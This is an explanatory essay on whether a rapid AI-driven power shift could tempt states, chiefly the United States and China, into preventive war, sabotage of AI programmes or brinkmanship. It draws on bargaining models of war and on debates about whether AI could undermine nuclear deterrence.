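# Preventive war, limited intervention and brinkmanship when AI is about to shift the balance of power

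## What are preventive war, limited intervention and brinkmanship?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders expect the state to be weaker later, though no attack on it is imminent. The usual cause is a neighbour that is industrialising, rearming or building a nuclear weapon. Researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could give states the same motive. If AI were about to make one country far stronger than its rivals, the rivals' leaders might choose to fight early, or to sabotage the AI programme, rather than wait until they had to obey that country. The question mostly concerns the United States and China, which lead in AI and have nuclear weapons.

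### Power shifts

A power shift is a change in what each of two states could expect to win or lose if they fought. It can happen in peacetime if one state's economy grows faster than the other's or its army acquires a weapon the other lacks. The state about to gain relative power is called the rising state, and the other is called the declining state.

A state can be stronger than its rival and still be losing ground to it. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of winning a war against its neighbour today, but only a 60% chance once the neighbour has finished rearming. It would still be the stronger side, but its leaders know that its odds are better now than they will be later. Germany's generals thought this way before the First World War. They commanded what was probably the best army in Europe, and they expected Russia's rearmament and new railways to erase their advantage by about 1917.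 Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the decision to go to war in 1914.

With AI, either of the two main powers could become the declining state. The United States builds the most advanced models, but it would be in decline if a Chinese programme were about to overtake it, as China would be if the American lead were about to grow much larger.

Decline alone does not explain a war, because war is costly and both sides would do better to settle. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short introduction to the logic, accepts that the two states will settle once the shift is over, but on terms that follow the new balance of power. The declining state may find those terms very bad, and its leaders attack if they prefer "a costly but advantageous war today" to that peace. A deal that locked in today's terms might suit both states, but the rising state would later have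 the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Preventive and preemptive war

People often confuse preventive war with preemptive war, which a state begins because its leaders believe the other side is about to strike. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's leaders decided to destroy the Egyptian air force on the ground. Whether Egypt would have attacked is still in dispute. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, was preventive. The Bush administration feared what Iraq might do in later years with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Iraq was not about to attack.

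The strategist Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by who has decided on war. In a preemptive war, the enemy has already decided to attack, and the victim can only disrupt the attack or absorb it. A preventive war is "a war of discretion" because the attacker could have stayed at peace. The more distant the danger, the more the attacker's leaders have to guess how bad it will be and when it will arrive. Gray also describes precautionary war, in which the attacker only suspects that a threat might emerge some day. Attacking an AI laboratory because its work might eventually lead to something dangerous would arguably be a precautionary war.

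Governments have an interest in describing preventive war as preemption, which is much easier to defend. The Bush administration's 2002 security strategy promised to "act preemptively" even where "uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy attack, which is prevention by Gray's definitions. Most scholars today regard preventive war as aggression, but Gray does not. He thinks prevention has been a routine motive for war throughout history and that force is occasionally the right answer to a growing danger, preferably through a raid rather than an invasion and occupation.

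### Limited intervention and escalation

A raid of that kind is a limited intervention, an act of force or sabotage that the attacker intends to keep small. Cyberattacks, blockades and strikes on a single facility all count. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes possible attacks on AI development in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, the electricity supply, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. The means include missiles, sabotage, hacking and assassination.

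According to Mueller, the response to an attack depends in large part on how destructive and outrageous it is and how easily the victim can trace it. A government can hardly bomb a data centre anonymously. It might well corrupt a rival's software without leaving clear evidence, but an attack subtle enough to deny may also do less damage.

"Limited" describes only the attacker's intentions. The victim may see the act very differently, and this is one source of escalation, a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND monograph for the US Air Force, counts an increase as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, sometimes shift during a conflict, and often go unstated.

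The RAND monograph describes several ways of crossing an escalation threshold. Escalation is deliberate when a government increases the violence to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally without realising that the enemy will see the act as escalation. It is accidental when, say, a pilot bombs the wrong target or a commander loses control of the troops. Clearer statements about what each side will not tolerate can reduce inadvertent escalation, but they do little to prevent accidents.

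### Coercion, nuclear weapons and brinkmanship

Coercion means getting a state to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening to hurt it. Deterrence, the more familiar form, aims to prevent an action, for example by threatening to retaliate against an invasion. Political scientists call threats that demand a change, such as handing over a province, "compellence". A declining state has particular reason to fear compellence, because it may soon have to take seriously threats from its rival that it could once have ignored.

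Nuclear weapons limit how far such threats can go. The most important factor is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Governments obtain it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy cannot reliably find. An attacker would have to destroy practically the whole force in one attempt that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If a few warheads survive, the attacker can lose several of its largest cities, and it is hard to think of a conquest worth that loss. Full-scale war between nuclear powers is therefore normally irrational, even for a government that is sure of winning on the battlefield.

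The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, illustrates the point with North Korea. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 percent of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion.

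This protection depends on the weapons' ability to survive an attack. The RAND monograph notes that new nuclear powers tend to lack survivable forces at first, so their leaders may feel pressure in a crisis to use the weapons before they lose them.

Nuclear powers can still have violent disputes, but in a different form. Fearon compares conflict before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which governments bid the amount of nuclear risk they are willing to run. A weaker state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one.

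Brinkmanship means pressuring a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk that events will run out of control. This can be more credible than threatening war directly. Few people would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war over a secondary issue, since carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. But they might believe that the same leader would send warships into a contested area, where a collision or a misread order could start a war that neither government had chosen.

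In October 1962 the US Navy blockaded Cuba to keep the Soviet Union from delivering more missiles there. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, an estimate cited in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The blockade was both a limited intervention, because it used fairly little force, and brinkmanship, because much of its effect came from the risk of escalation.

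### What AI adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Usage varies. Mueller counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself without human help. Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, because nobody can say in advance what such a system could do.

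An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that occurs when AI does the AI research, and each generation of systems helps to build a better one that does the research faster. This might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all the others.

Speed is a large part of the worry. Most power shifts take years or decades, which leaves time to rearm, find allies or negotiate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that superintelligence could arrive very quickly in an intelligence explosion. They also report that some analysts fear superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would undermine second-strike capability, which gives nuclear powers their main reason not to fight.

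It is uncertain whether AI will do any of this, and Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat it. But beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war more than the technology itself does. As Mueller points out, leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right.

### The main states, and why the question arises now

The American debate treats AI as a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of steps that "slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from a September 2026 news report. They add that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building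 new AI systems, and that this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

A race for AI could make a crisis over Taiwan harder to contain, because China claims the island as its territory and Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, without which nobody can train a leading model. Mueller also notes that in a war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI, either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or its forces.

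This does not mean that Beijing or Washington is planning such an attack. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Similarly, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He adds that this could change if one side suddenly faced the prospect of strategic defeat.

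### Fight now, attack in a limited way, or wait

Leaders who expect a rival to pull ahead through AI have broadly three options. The first is preventive war, which means fighting now, while their relative strength is at its peak. Gray calls this a gamble, because the attacker has the initiative at first but soon loses it without a quick victory. Attackers often persuade themselves that they will win quickly. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* traces many wars to a theory of rapid victory, often one built on new technology. Germany went to war in 1914 with a plan to beat France fast and then turn on Russia. It lost after four years and 10 million deaths, and the gamble is far worse against a nuclear power.

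States can instead launch a limited attack, hoping to delay a rival's AI programme while keeping their own losses tolerable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance with a standing threat of such sabotage.

Governments can also wait. The fear, as Mazarr describes it, is that this will lead to economic, technological and military subjugation. But waiting need not be passive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. A government that waits is betting that its rival's advantage will be smaller, slower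 to develop or easier to copy than the pessimists think.

The leading state may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether governments might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival.

A limited attack may not stay limited, even if it looks like the moderate choice. If one government's agents wreck a data centre, the other government cannot tell whether the sabotage is the start of a bigger operation, and it may hit back to discourage a repeat. The attacker, meanwhile, may find that the AI programme has survived and that the remaining sites are now guarded, so another attempt would need missiles rather than saboteurs. Each government can think its own steps are measured and still end up in the war it was trying to avoid. Mueller therefore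 warns governments against secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are prepared for exposure and the escalation that might follow.

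## Why would a state fight now instead of making a deal?

War destroys lives and wealth that the two sides could have kept, so both governments would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. If leaders are rational and know that fighting is destructive, something must be stopping them from reaching the deal. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that, in widely used textbooks, the idea of war as failed bargaining has since replaced the older picture of states simply seeking victory.

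Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state on average, so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range. The range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the cost rises.

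A military advantage shifts the range of deals that both states would prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If one state had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to that state and nothing to its opponent, so they could settle on any split that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100. The weaker state would get a poor deal, but it would do no better by fighting. Expecting to gain more than they lose therefore doesn't fully explain why leaders go to war, since they could usually gain as much and lose less by threatening war and settling.

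Fearon assumes that leaders do not like to gamble with their countries and would rather have half the stake for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. He mentions Hitler as a possible exception. He also sets aside leaders who are irrational, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thinks such leaders matter, but that we cannot tell how much until we know whether fully rational states would fight too.

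### What stops the deal

One obstacle is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and willingness to fight. If both states in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both.

The two governments can't easily solve this problem by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to lie. A government that would accept a poor deal can get a better one by claiming it would rather fight, so its rival learns almost nothing from the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. A government can make its words more believable by mobilising troops or taking some other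 step that a bluffer would hesitate to take. But a step convincing enough to work often raises the risk of war.

Sometimes a government would lose its advantage by revealing its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia, which did not believe that Japan would dare to attack, made no real concessions. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

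Fearon gives less weight to the possibility that the stake cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could hardly share. But states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if a state has a 60% chance of winning an indivisible territory by war, a lottery with the same odds gives both sides the same chances without the destruction. States do not settle disputes this way because neither side can bind itself to accept the result, so the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the territory.

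The obstacle that matters most for preventive war is a commitment problem, which can arise even when nobody is mistaken about anything. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, to avoid an attack while it was still rearming. Fearon argues that such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its leaders had intended earlier.

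In this account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it fears invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over American policy. The worry about AI is similar, because a government could believe that its rival would never bomb or occupy it and still fear having to do what the rival wanted.

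Private information explains many crises, but Powell thinks researchers have relied on it too much. Before the Second World War, British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they grew more certain of his aims. If uncertainty had caused the war, learning what he wanted should have made it easier for Britain to satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because after a few years of fighting each side has a fairly accurate idea of the other's strength.

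Powell finds the same mechanism in seemingly different situations. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use the improved position to demand more. When striking first brings a big military advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. In each case, accepting peace today may leave a state much weaker tomorrow, and no promise its opponent makes today can make up for that.

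### A sudden power shift in numbers

A small model, simplified from those of Fearon and Powell, shows when this is enough to cause a war. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue of a province. Both care somewhat less about later years, as measured by the discount factor δ. If δ is 0.9, next year's revenue is worth nine tenths of this year's, and revenue of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today.

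The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and p₂ if it fought after the power shift, which happens next year. The winner keeps the province for good. War also costs each side d a year from then on, in lost lives, trade and wealth. For the declining state, war now is therefore worth

(p₁ − d) / (1 − δ).

The rising state can try to buy peace, but the most it can hand over in the first year is the whole revenue, which is 1. From the second year it has the upper hand. Following Fearon, suppose that it then makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. It will leave the declining state just enough to make war not worth starting, which is p₂ − d a year, or nothing if that number is negative. So waiting is worth at most

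1 + δ × max(0, p₂ − d) / (1 − δ).

If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.6 and d = 0.2, war now is worth 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 to the declining state. If the shift cuts its chance of winning to 0.2, a later war would gain it nothing, so its rival can take the entire province from the second year on. Waiting is then worth only 1, even with the rival offering the whole province this year, so the declining state attacks.

Both states would prefer another outcome to war. The war is worth 4 to the declining state and 2 to the rising one, out of a total of 10. If the rising state handed over the first year's revenue and a third of the revenue in every later year, the declining state would again get 4, and the rising state would get 6. The rising state would gladly sign that treaty. But in the second year it could stop paying, and the declining state would then be too weak to gain anything by fighting.

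If the shift cuts the chance of winning only to 0.55, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.35 / 0.1, or 4.15. That is slightly better than war, so the peace holds. War becomes the better choice if the shift cuts the chance of winning below about 0.53.

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same fall from 0.6 to 0.2 were spread over five years, with the declining state's chances at 0.54 after one year, then 0.47, 0.39, 0.30 and finally 0.20. The rising state could then avoid war by giving up nearly all the revenue in each of those years. The declining state would never do better by attacking, because each year's concession would make up for that year's loss of strength. A rapid advance in AI could therefore be more dangerous than decades of faster economic growth that led to the same balance of power.

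These thresholds depend heavily on who can dictate terms after the shift. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers, and the rising state accepts anything as good as war. Under that assumption, waiting would be worth 4.6 in the first example, and war would break out only if the declining state's chance of winning fell below about 0.13. More generally, war occurs in Powell's model when one side's power grows within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. Real negotiations probably fall between the two versions, so the direction of these results is more reliable than any particular number.

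The examples so far have assumed that war does modest damage, but a nuclear war can be represented by raising d to 0.7. War now is then worth (0.6 − 0.7) / 0.1, or −1, even though the declining state would probably win. Waiting is still worth at least 1 if the rising state gives up the first year's revenue, and at least 0 if it gives up nothing. No power shift, however large or sudden, then makes war the better choice, because the declining state can always give up the province and keep its cities.

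That conclusion assumes the province is all the declining state has to lose. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage might go on to dismantle the state's armed forces, replace its government or impoverish its people. Suppose the rival would inflict a yearly harm of k from the second year on, and the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2. Waiting is now worth 1 − 9k, and war is still worth −1, so war becomes preferable again once k exceeds about 0.22. The harm need not be certain, since a one in ten chance of a harm ten times as large counts the same in this calculation.

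This threshold for starting a nuclear war is low, partly because it rests on assumptions that favor attacking. A cost of 0.7 a year is mild for a nuclear war. At a cost of 2 a year, k would have to exceed about 1.67. The calculation also assumes that a state loses only the province if it attacks early and is defeated. If the victor would impose the same harm on a beaten attacker, which seems likely, the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.4. And if the declining state would still have a 0.55 chance of winning after the power shift, no value of k would justify attacking now, because the state could wait to see how its rival behaved and fight later if it had to. So fear of subjugation can outweigh fear of nuclear war only if leaders also expect to become nearly helpless.

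The declining state cannot observe k, which depends on how the rival would use its power. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a state that is unsure whether its interests really conflict with those of the rising state. If the declining state uses limited measures short of war to contain its rival, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes stronger evidence of good intentions, strong enough to avert preventive war even when the power shift is large. War occurs in this model only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. This is more hopeful than Fearon's account, in which the rising state's promises are unreliable whatever its leaders are like. But evidence about today's leaders is less informative about their successors, who would inherit the same advantage.

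Fearon does not think the preventive motive is usually enough to start a war. He argues that German leaders in July 1914 seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside, and that their fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk a war they might still have avoided. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

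### Bargaining over power itself

If the rising state's future strength is the problem, that state could offer to give some of it up. Fearon raises this possibility briefly, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) builds a formal model around it. Two states with full information about each other negotiate over a territory, as usual, and also over the resources that decide who would win a war. Chadefaux proves that the states in the model never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift in power.

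In the numerical example, a rising state that accepted limits on its arms, so that its rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.55 instead of 0.2, would be much weaker than it could have been. But it would avoid a war and end up with 5.85 instead of 2. Its rival would not need to trust it to keep a promise about how it used its power, because the rising state would not have that power.

States have made bargains like this. After the First World War the United States began to build a navy "second to none", and it could afford to overtake Britain's. But it accepted limits under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases have gone unnoticed, because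 governments often decide quietly not to build what would alarm their neighbours.

He also describes several reasons why such a bargain might fail, and most of them apply to AI.

Some sources of power, such as an army's experience, are hard to give away. Chadefaux does not consider this a serious obstacle to a deal, because skill and morale count for little without material resources, which states can limit. By that reasoning, a government worried about AI could negotiate over chips and data centres. But a trained model is a file, so a government that promised to delete it could keep a copy, and its researchers would still know how to build another.

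Power may also grow in large steps. Chadefaux gives the example of a country's first nuclear weapon, because a state cannot reassure its neighbours by acquiring only part of one. If AI capabilities improved in sudden jumps, the rising state might have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that it became vulnerable itself.

A deal is also harder to reach when the same resource produces both military power and wealth. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. In his model, bargaining over territory or money that serves both purposes can end in war if the two states value the future differently. The risk is greatest when the rising state is impatient and the declining state is patient, because the rising state will then not make the large early concessions its rival needs. AI is this kind of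 resource, since a general-purpose model that plans military operations can also write software and discover drugs. A limit strict enough to reassure a rival could therefore be very expensive at home.

A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux shows that this can make war rational even when everyone is fully informed. If the United States slowed its AI industry to reassure China, it would have to consider what Russia might do with the extra time. A deal may also put leaders in danger at home. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he had signed a naval agreement that many on the right regarded as treason. Leaders also cannot guarantee that the next government will honour a deal.

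### When a build-up is hard to see

Chadefaux assumes that each state can see what the other has. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when states cannot. It observes that most large, rapid power shifts come from military investments, such as a weapons programme, rather than from economic growth. A government chooses whether to make such an investment, and other states can deter it.

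Their model predicts peace if everyone can see the investment. The government knows that its rival would attack before the weapon was ready, so it does not start the programme. But if the programme might go undetected, the government may be tempted to finish it in secret and reveal it only once the weapon is ready. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The attacker can therefore reason correctly from what it knows and still go to war over a programme that does not exist. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an obvious comparison, since inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that the Bush administration had feared.

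The suspicion does not have to be very strong. In the first numerical example, with d at 0.2, say the declining state currently receives 0.6 of the revenue. If its rival has no secret programme, this continues for ever and is worth 6. If the rival does have one, the declining state gets 0.6 this year and nothing afterwards. War now is worth 4 either way, so the declining state should attack if it believes that the chance of a secret programme is above about 37%. A government that acted at that threshold would be attacking an innocent rival nearly two times out of three. This calculation leaves out the rival's chance to prove its innocence by letting in inspectors, but doing so may reveal other military secrets.

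AI progress is harder to observe than a missile force. Missiles need silos, submarines or launch vehicles, and a country that wants reliable missiles has to test them in flight, where foreign radars and satellites can track them. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its computing capacity from its size and power supply. But they cannot tell whether it is training a new model, running an old one for customers or doing something unrelated to AI. With a better algorithm, researchers might also get far more capability out of the same machines without any change visible from outside.

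A company can also keep its strongest model for internal use. Its rivals would then have to judge its progress from older products. If the internal model was doing AI research, the gap between it and the models outsiders could see could grow quickly.

Even developers may not know exactly what their AI systems can do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's framework to conflict between humans and AI systems, but part of its argument also applies to conflict between states. He points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. A war fought with new kinds of AI weapons would also have no precedent from which to estimate the odds. Two governments could therefore share all their information and still disagree about who would win. Fearon would attribute this disagreement to the limits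 of human reasoning rather than to private information, but it would still narrow the bargaining range.

Governments would also have reasons to mislead each other. In 1955 the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once at an air show, to make its fleet look bigger. A government that was behind in AI might exaggerate its capabilities in the same way to discourage an attack or win concessions. One that was ahead might prefer to hide its lead. It could not easily demonstrate a new cyberweapon, for instance, without giving its rival a chance to study the weapon and prepare a defence.

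Spies inside a rival's leading AI project could remove much of this uncertainty. Whether that would make war less likely depends on what they found. A government that had put the chance of a secret programme at 20% might relax if its spies found nothing, but would cross the threshold for war if they found one. In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness prevents war because the threat of preventive war deters the rival from starting the programme. Between nuclear powers that threat is much less believable. With d at 0.7, the declining state would rather lose the province than carry out the threat, and its rival knows this. A visible AI programme might therefore go ahead anyway, unless the declining state could stop it with far less harm to itself than a war would bring.

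## Could AI shift power fast enough to tempt a government into war?

A nuclear power's leaders would be tempted to start a preventive war against another nuclear power only if they expected their own country to become nearly helpless soon. A rival's ordinary lead in technology would not make them expect that. AI would have to improve very quickly in one country, and that country would have to turn the improvement into weapons or wealth before its rival could catch up. Analysts disagree about how likely this is, and much of the disagreement is about armies, factories and nuclear missiles rather than AI itself.

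### What would make an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive attack. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430* from RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The temptation depends partly on how fast and how large the expected power shift is, and on how long the advantage would last. A lead that a government could close in a year is hardly worth going to war over. Leaders also have to judge how well preventive action would work, since they would gain little by attacking an AI programme that could recover within months. Finally, they have to weigh what they could lose by acting, which against a nuclear power could include whole cities.

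The remaining variable is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, even without fighting. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few British leaders expected to have to fight the Americans or submit to them.

The authors think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect that the change will be rapid and that the first state with AGI will keep its lead. They might then gamble on an attack if they thought it wouldn't start a general war.

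The risk of preventive war is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces. Factories had electricity for decades before most of them reorganised their work around it. If AI spreads in a similar way, a state that falls behind has time to copy the leader, and its government need not fear a permanent disadvantage. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says powerful AI that behaved like a relatively normal technology would be good for stability. AI that improved itself and changed the military balance very quickly would make preventive attacks more likely.

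Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and it might have new weapons that made an attack easier. A state without AGI would have more to fear, but it would have to act on a forecast of what AGI could do.

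### The case for a large and sudden shift

AI might shift power suddenly by speeding up AI research itself. Suppose one country's laboratories automate their research and make it ten times as fast, while a rival six months behind still works at the old pace. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), therefore finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion.

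The leading state would then have to turn better AI into power over its rivals. According to Mueller, advocates of AGI expect it to provide military and cyber weapons that other states cannot resist, a defence against large-scale nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

Cyber operations are the most immediate of these, because an AI system can carry them out without waiting for a factory to build anything. AI that found flaws in software faster than defenders could repair them might disable power grids or military communications. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a government might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent instantly.

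Nuclear forces depend heavily on concealment, which AI might weaken. A submarine makes noise, disturbs the water and distorts the Earth's magnetic field. These signals are faint, but software that combined readings from thousands of sensors might recognise a pattern that human analysts would miss. Mobile launchers are easier to photograph but hard to track between satellite passes. If some missiles survived an attack, better missile defences might shoot them down. The defences would have to tell warheads from decoys within minutes, and AI could help with that too.

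A state threatened in this way could build more weapons or keep them on higher alert. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the attacker would overcome these countermeasures faster than the defender could devise new ones. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

Economic growth would shift power more slowly, but the shift could be enormous. An economy that grew by 30% a year would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years, while one that grew by 3% would be about a third larger. If the two started at the same size, the faster-growing one could eventually outspend the other on everything.

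Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the most extreme outcome a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which one state controls the fate of its rivals. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the first premise of the argument for MAIM is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption about what Chinese leaders would think, and there is little direct evidence for it.

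Speed would also leave governments little time to adapt. Brundage points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and after much diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is willing to assume that AI will become far more capable than people, but he disputes that this would let a state with such AI escape nuclear retaliation.

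A disarming attack could easily fail even if each part of it were very likely to work. Suppose there are 100 submarines, launchers and other targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker should expect retaliation. Even at 99.9% per target, something survives about one time in ten. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently, which is too simple. A breakthrough in finding submarines would improve the odds against all of them at once, while a single unnoticed fault could ruin the whole attack.

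Fearon accepts that AI might produce better simulations of such an attack. But these would still rest on many assumptions, and without a real test, leaders could not tell whether the forecasts were accurate or badly misleading.

He also describes many ways a threatened state could respond. It could build decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the rival's territory. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in on a merchant ship or in a shipment of drugs.

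Fearon thinks cyberattacks would have limited effect on nuclear forces for similar reasons. Governments already keep much of the equipment that controls these weapons off outside networks, and could do so more thoroughly. Officers could also authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. If an attacker did disable communications, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defenders restored contact.

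Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could control people's minds. If it could brainwash generals and heads of state, no precaution would protect the deterrent. He considers this fanciful, and thinks that if it did happen, nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five biggest problems.

Some countermeasures, such as a new class of submarine, would take many years, so a government that learned of a breakthrough in submarine detection could not wait for them. It could disperse its launchers and deploy decoys much sooner, but putting its force on higher alert would make it more likely to fire by mistake. The dispute between Fearon and Pimpale is therefore partly about whether an attacker with better AI could finish its preparations before the defender repaired its deterrent. Fearon's answer seems more plausible for a large and varied nuclear force, because the attacker has to find and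 destroy nearly everything, while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. China has less room for error because its force is smaller than America's.

Fearon also admits that small improvements could be dangerous. A state that became somewhat better at destroying its rival's missiles would probably not attack for that reason alone, but both governments might fear a first strike more in an intense crisis. The rival would build more weapons to restore its deterrent, which could be expensive and risky.

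### AI as an aid to deception

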